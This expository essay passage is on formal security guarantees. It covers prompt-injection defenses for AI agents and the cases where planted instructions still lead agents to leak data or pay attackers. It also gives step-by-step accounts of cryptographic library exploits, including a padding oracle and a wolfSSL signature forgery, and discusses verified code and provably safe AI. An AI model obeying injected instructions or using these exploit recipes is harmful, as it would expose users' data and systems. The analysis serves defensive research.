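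Under this definition, code that blocks every action makes any agent secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent still works. The definition can also count a leak as harmless. If an agent lets strangers guess a secret number and tells them whether they are right, an attacker can already tell any two numbers apart by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the number outright therefore doesn't violate the definition. Dongol gives a stricter definition for such cases. The theory doesn't cover injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, or agents whose model chooses every action as it goes.

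### Proving who authorized an action

The enforcing code also needs a record of what the user has approved. Online services commonly issue an assistant an access token, a string that it presents with each request to show that its user has granted it access. The service can sign the token together with its expiry date and permitted uses, so that nobody without the signing key can feasibly alter them. But a valid token for sending email shows only that the user lets the assistant send email, not that the user wanted this particular email, so an assistant following planted instructions can present the same valid token.

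In one of Dongol's examples, Alice must approve every email her agent sends, but her approval covers whatever it sends next. She approves a reply. Before it goes out, the model follows a planted instruction and sends her private data. That email uses up the approval, so the code blocks the reply she wanted. If her approval covered only the exact reply, the code would block the email containing her private data.

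Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system of the same name that uses cryptography to tie each approval to one exact request:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an invoice to a named approver.
2. A trusted component outside the agent adds the caller's verified identity and the session, and writes the complete request in a fixed format.
3. It computes a tag from the request with HMAC-SHA256, a function that combines a message with a secret key. The policy engine attaches its decision to that tag.
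4. A separate executor, the only component that can send email, recomputes the tag from the request it receives. It sends the email only if the tags match and the approval is recent and unused.

If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the tag no longer matches, even if an attacker fully controls the agent, as long as the trusted components are intact. An attacker has a 2^-256 chance of guessing a 256-bit tag on each attempt, so this check has a security margin like a cipher's. If the component that checks approvals shouldn't be able to create them, a public-key signature can replace the tag.

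SecureClaw also keeps sensitive data away from the agent, giving it only short summaries and reference numbers. With the small model GPT-4o mini, four of the 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 198 against an undefended agent. The defended agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, down from 68 without the defense.

Only the tags and signatures in these designs rest on a hardness assumption. Labels, fixed plans and policy checks would hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as the code and policies are correct.

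### Where the guarantees stop

A planted instruction can still do harm through an action the rules allow. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss, text planted in a calendar entry can change what the email says, even though the rules prevent it from adding a recipient.

The problem is worse when the user's task is to follow instructions in an untrusted text. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. Both successes came in a task that told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The same case got past CaMeL in its designers' tests, and they consider it outside their threat model. Labels can be used to block both the real payment and the fake one, but not to block only the fake one. Another task told the agent to follow a file's instructions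 precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it gave the file's author control of every tool. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies turned off.

Rules also achieve little when a single permitted action can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tests agents that use a computer's command line. Permission checks modeled on CaMeL and another system, Progent, did not measurably improve security, while a model trained to ignore injected instructions did. The checks probably didn't help because permission to run commands leaves little for a rule to restrict. They were simplified adaptations, however, so the result doesn't show that the full systems would fail. Agents that click on a screen have a similar weakness. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an advertisement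 that imitated a cookie notice fooled the agent, and a check of the page's underlying code caught only the simpler version of the attack.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them current. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he has trouble thinking them through himself. The labels have to be right too. Dongol points out that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. When the rules can't settle a case, the system asks the user, and people who get many such requests start approving all of them. If a user carelessly approves an attacker's request, it gets a valid tag.

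All these designs except context minimization treat the user's request as trusted. If a user pastes text from a malicious website into a request, that text gets the user's full authority. Asking for help making a poison doesn't exceed the agent's permissions, so permission rules can't replace filters that detect dangerous requests.

Agents that are each secure can still form an insecure system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the first to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept this text away from their privileged models, but the messaging agent received the summary as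 part of its user's request and wrote a program that also sent the email. The repair is to pass instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the repair, so the 0.2% score alone would have given little hint of the flaw.

The enforcing code can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when a program actually changes it. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and, through an intermediate step, changes it only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries a program after a failure, using code that doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked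 an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can leak one more bit until the attacker has the whole secret. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean and proved that it rules out the kind of labeling error they found in CaMeL.

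## Verified software and the failures around sound ciphers

The labeling errors in CaMeL were ordinary programming mistakes, and the software around ciphers contains such mistakes too. AES fits in a few hundred lines of code, while the wolfSSL library, which handles encrypted connections, has about two million by its developer's count. People who want to read encrypted data usually look for a mistake in code like that or steal the key, because attacking the cipher itself is hopeless.

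### How encrypted systems fail

Heartbleed, announced in April 2014, was a missing length check in OpenSSL, the library that much of the web uses for encrypted connections. A computer could send a server a short message along with its stated length, and the server would send the message back. If an attacker sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned the byte followed by whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords and the server's private key. The faulty code had been public for two years when the bug was announced.

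Other systems leak information through their error messages. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed how to read encrypted messages using only a server's responses about whether the messages it received were correctly formatted. His attack works on cipher block chaining, a mode in which the recipient decrypts each 16-byte block with AES and XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block. Senders fill the last block with padding, which is one byte of value 1, or two bytes of value 2, and so on.

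1. The attacker intercepts a message, picks a block to read, and sends it to the server behind a block of their own.
2. They try all 256 values for the last byte of their own block. The server normally complains about the padding unless the last decrypted byte is 1.
3. XORing 1 with the value that worked gives the last byte of AES's output. XORing that with the last byte of the real previous block gives a byte of the message.
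4. The attacker then aims for two bytes of value 2 to get the next byte, and continues through the block.

A padding-oracle attack can read a block in about 4,096 tries at most, compared with 2^128 to guess the key, and it does so without breaking AES. The chosen-plaintext game gives the attacker no access to decryption, so a proof of security in that game doesn't cover this attack. Hiding the error message wasn't enough to prevent it. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson recovered data from tiny differences in how long servers took to reject a message. Newer modes such as AES-GCM add a tag that lets the recipient reject altered messages.

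An attacker who steals a key doesn't have to break the cryptography. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access tokens and read email at more than 20 organizations, including the US State Department. Microsoft used that key only for consumer accounts, but a programming error made its email service accept it for business and government accounts too.

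### What AI models found in cryptographic libraries

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reported that the model had found weaknesses in some of the world's most popular cryptography libraries. Attackers could use them to forge certificates or decrypt messages, for example. All of the weaknesses came from mistakes in the code, not from the algorithms.

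The worst flaw in wolfSSL was in how it checked certificates, which are statements signed by a trusted authority that a public key belongs to a particular website. Each certificate names the algorithm used to sign it. wolfSSL hashed the certificate's content according to that name but checked the signature according to the type of the authority's key, and never checked that the two agreed. Some algorithms do their own hashing, so wolfSSL skipped that step for them. An attacker could name one of these algorithms in a certificate from an authority that uses ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme. wolfSSL then ran the ECDSA check on an empty hash, which it treated as zero.

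Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains why this is fatal. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. The check computes

(e/s)G + (r/s)Q,

where e is the hash, G is a fixed point on the curve and Q is the authority's public key, and accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of the result matches r. If e is zero, the first term disappears, and with it any connection to what the certificate claims. The attacker picks a number k, sets r to the x-coordinate of kQ, and sets s to r/k. Then r/s equals k, and the check succeeds. Anyone could impersonate any website to a program that relied on wolfSSL, using only public information, while the mathematical problem behind ECDSA remained as hard as ever.

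Anthropic reported the flaw on 26 March, and wolfSSL released a fix on 8 April. The release notes, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, list several affected signature algorithms, including the quantum-resistant ML-DSA. wolfSSL credits Mythos Preview with finding eight flaws that its own tests had missed, even though the company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other AI models.

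Botan, another library, had a function that was meant to check whether a certificate was in the user's list of trusted ones. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, it checked only whether the list contained a certificate with the same name and identifier. An attacker could copy both from a trusted authority into a certificate they had signed themselves, and Botan would then check that certificate against itself. The fix took one line. Anthropic credits "Claude" with the discovery without specifying the model.

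OpenSSL (2026) fixed a set of flaws in June. The most serious, which a security firm found with Claude, let a malicious signed email corrupt memory on the recipient's computer. Another, which several people reported, resembled a padding oracle. An attacker could capture a message encrypted with AES-GCM and relabel it as using a mode without a tag. If the receiving program revealed whether decryption had worked, the attacker could gain the equivalent of the message's key. The attacker could also shorten the tag to one byte, which raised a forgery's chance of passing from 1 in 2^128 to 1 in 256. A third flaw made OpenSSL ignore the value that must differ for each message in AES-OCB mode, but only in programs that used an interface its documentation advises against. An Anthropic employee reported that flaw, though the advisory doesn't say that AI found it.

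AI now finds vulnerabilities in open-source software much faster than people fix them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, counting findings from all its Claude models, and knew of patches for 629. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent many others to the projects without outside review.

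Systems that use AES are therefore not automatically as durable as AES itself, partly because libraries keep changing while AES has stayed the same. Botan's lookup function became dangerous only in version 3.11.0, when developers extended other code, assuming that the function compared whole certificates (OSV, *CVE-2026-34580*, 2026).

### Specification, proof and checker

Programmers can rule out many such mistakes with a machine-checked proof. They start with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. For Botan's function, the specification could be that it answers "yes" exactly when the given certificate is on the list. The proof shows that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a separate program called a checker verifies each step. A proof for the faulty function would have failed, because two different certificates can have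 the same name. A test would have revealed the problem only if someone had tried such a pair.

The checker catches gaps in reasoning, such as the one in KINDI's security proof, but people still have to judge whether the specification matches what they intended. Users also have to trust the checker, the compiler, and the hardware.

#### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what its specification requires. This rules out crashes, reads outside allowed memory and many other errors. Later proofs showed that the specification itself keeps programs from tampering with each other's data or reading it, and that the compiled code for one type of processor matches the C code.

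The first proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, including 11 specific to seL4, and was around 200,000 lines long. It uncovered 144 defects in the code, after testing had found 16. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines of code, a proof for wolfSSL's two million lines would take about 2,500 person-years. This comparison is rough, because kernels are unusually hard to verify, but it shows why few developers have tried.

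Problems since then have come from outside the proven part. seL4's developers have fixed bugs in versions the proof doesn't cover, including the multicore version. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read the kernel's memory. The proofs assumed that the hardware prevented this, and the developers had to add a workaround. The proofs also don't cover information leaked through timing.

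#### HACL*

HACL* is a library of verified cryptographic code that Firefox and Linux use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews its record over nine years. Researchers and students wrote 245,000 lines in F*, a language for programs and proofs, and tools turned them into about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The proofs cover memory safety and agreement with mathematical descriptions of the algorithms.

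The developers twice found mistakes in those descriptions and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different machines, such as the code that handles byte order. This is a very good record for nine years of use, and the errors were where one would expect them with this method. Bhargavan, who helped develop HACL*, has an interest in the result, but he also lists the tools that users still have to trust.

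His company, Cryspen, has had more trouble with a newer library, libcrux. In February 2026 Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy, replied with three. By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant in the description of ML-KEM, were in specifications and proofs. Code that has been proved to match a wrong specification is still wrong. Testing against known correct answers can catch such errors because the tests don't depend on the specification.

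Kobeissi, of Symbolic Software, found the same kinds of problem in Amazon's verified cryptography but thought Amazon documented the limits better. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extends the criticism to Cryspen's verification tools. The dispute is partly about marketing, since both sides agree that "formally verified" rarely applies to a whole library.

### Can AI write the proofs?

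AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any wrong proof and the model can try again. Repeated attempts, which help attackers get past a prompt filter, help the defender here. Nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

Results from 2025 varied widely by programming language. Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues gave models 12,504 exact specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, where an automatic solver does much of the proving, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. VERINA, another 2025 benchmark, tested models on small programming problems in Lean. The best model proved fewer than 5% of its programs correct on the first attempt, and only about half of the specifications it wrote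 were both sound and complete.

Cryptographic protocols are harder to specify. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 700 formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes, written for seven verification tools. The best model, Claude 3.5, scored 48.7 out of 100. Most models could explain existing descriptions and fill in missing parts, but struggled to write new ones, translate them between tools or repair them. A small omission can produce a misleading result, because a tool can't report the failure of a property it wasn't set to check. People make mistakes too, and nearly half of the 3,590 existing files that Li and colleagues ran through the tools produced an error or timed out.

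Claude 3.5 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do. In October, OpenAI had a Lean proof of its model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within a day. AI has probably made it easy to produce proofs for short programs that already have a specification. These measurements don't show how much work it would take to verify and maintain a library as large as wolfSSL. They also suggest that writing the specification, which a checker can't do, will take up a growing share of the work.

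### Proving which model ran

A proof can also cover a single computation. Someone who pays for a large AI model may want to know that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. The provider can publish a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced this output from this input and reveals nothing else about the weights.

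Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Running a model mostly involves multiplying matrices. Suppose the provider claims that AB = C, where all three are n × n matrices. Calculating AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, but a checker can pick a random column of n numbers, v, and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes only 3n². If all arithmetic is modulo a prime p and C is wrong, the two results match with probability at most 1/p. Practical systems use more elaborate versions of this test and combine them with cryptography that hides the weights.

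Producing the proof is slow. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed just under 15 minutes on a graphics processor to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, several hundred times as long as an ordinary run, which takes roughly a second. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. In 2025, a system called zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size, in under 25 seconds. At those rates, a provider could prove occasional answers for an audit, but hardly every answer.

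The guarantee is as strong as the cryptography behind it, but it covers only which model ran. If a jailbreak makes the model explain how to mix a poison, the provider can prove that the model gave that answer, and the same is true of a model with a backdoor. A regulator could use such proofs to confirm that a company deployed the model it had submitted for testing, but would still need the tests to judge whether the model was safe.

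### Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to the behavior of advanced AI. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that this is the only way to control AI more capable than people. In their plan, people would state requirements, AI systems would write programs and prove that the programs meet those requirements, and hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. Other AI tools would extract anything useful a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, people could use its work without trusting it, much as they can use AES without knowing who will attack it.

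*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be an upper bound on the probability of a serious accident. Dalrymple set out to build tools for this through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the British research agency ARIA. Tegmark's 2025 work with Bursuc addresses the more tractable problem of software that already has a specification.

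Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. The philosopher James Fetzer had made the same point about ordinary programs in 1988. Dickson also argued that the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or the manipulation of a society, involve biology and human behavior that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the current state of the world accurately enough to use it.

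A car's braking system illustrates the objection. Suppose engineers prove that a car traveling at 20 meters per second will always stop before an obstacle 50 meters away if its brakes slow it by at least 5 meters per second every second. The stopping distance is at most 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 meters. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 meter per second every second, and it would need 200 meters to stop. The car would then hit the obstacle even though the proof is valid, because the proof assumes stronger braking.

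Supporters can reply that a world model can be inaccurate as long as it errs on the side of caution. Engineers could assume ice everywhere and slow the car down. This works when they know roughly how bad things can get, as they do for brakes, bridges and aircraft. seL4 is also encouraging, since its proof has held up well even though hardware sometimes violates its assumptions. But nobody knows a safe upper limit on what an unfamiliar organism could do, or on how people might respond to a persuasive message. Under a model cautious enough to cover every possibility, the AI couldn't do anything useful. Dickson's objections therefore seem right about the largest risks, but they leave plenty of valuable uses for proofs in software and well-understood machines.

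### Which defensive tasks have an exact specification

| Task | What counts as success | What a defense can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a message secret | Attackers gain no useful advantage in a security game | A cipher such as AES |
| Checking a signature | The program accepts only what the key's owner signed | A hardness assumption and verified code |
| Removing a memory error | The program never touches memory it hasn't reserved | A proof, or checks while it runs |
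| Limiting an agent's tools | No call breaks the written policy | Ordinary code, if the policy is right |
| Showing which model ran | The output came from the committed weights | A zero-knowledge proof |
| Resisting small image changes | The label stays the same within a set distance | A certificate, for very small changes |
| Recognizing malware | A test run can show harm but can't rule it out | Testing and learned judgment |
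| Judging a user's intent | No exact definition | Learned or human judgment |
| Judging a new biological design | No exact definition | Experts, experiments and learned judgment |

Memory errors are the clearest case for automation. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them partly because a standard tool detects them while a program runs, which makes a model's reports easy to confirm. An earlier Claude model sent 112 such reports to the makers of Firefox, and all were correct. If a certificate check wrongly accepts a certificate, such a tool doesn't detect the error because the program runs normally. To catch it, someone must first specify what the check should do. With a specification, an AI system could write a patch and prove that the patch removes the error without changing how the program handles valid input.

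Programming languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, but they let programmers switch off the protection where code has to control hardware directly. Mythos Preview found a memory error in an unprotected section of software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

Malware shows that an exact definition isn't always enough. No program can decide correctly, for every other program, whether it will ever do harm. The same mathematical limit applies to memory errors, but there the defender writes the code and can simplify it until a proof succeeds. A malware scanner has to classify code that an attacker has deliberately made confusing. An operator can avoid the problem by running only programs that come with a proof or a trusted signature, but that rules out most of the software people use.

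The text of a request often contains no information about the user's intent. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about overdoses, and better training can't help a filter tell them apart if it sees only the text. The operator could ask for proof that the user is a nurse, which turns part of the problem into checking a digital signature, but that proof wouldn't rule out a nurse who intends to poison someone.

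Biological risk can also be split in this way. A company that makes DNA to order can prove that its software rejects every sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, and every sequence within a set number of changes from them. But nobody can yet calculate whether a sequence unlike anything on the list would make a virus more contagious. Experts therefore have to decide what belongs on the list, and an attacker will look for something they left out.

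Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defenses that work mainly by making attacks tedious, because a model can complete tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain useful. A filter for intent or biological risk is mostly the first kind of defense, so its operators have to assume that attempts to bypass it will take less effort.
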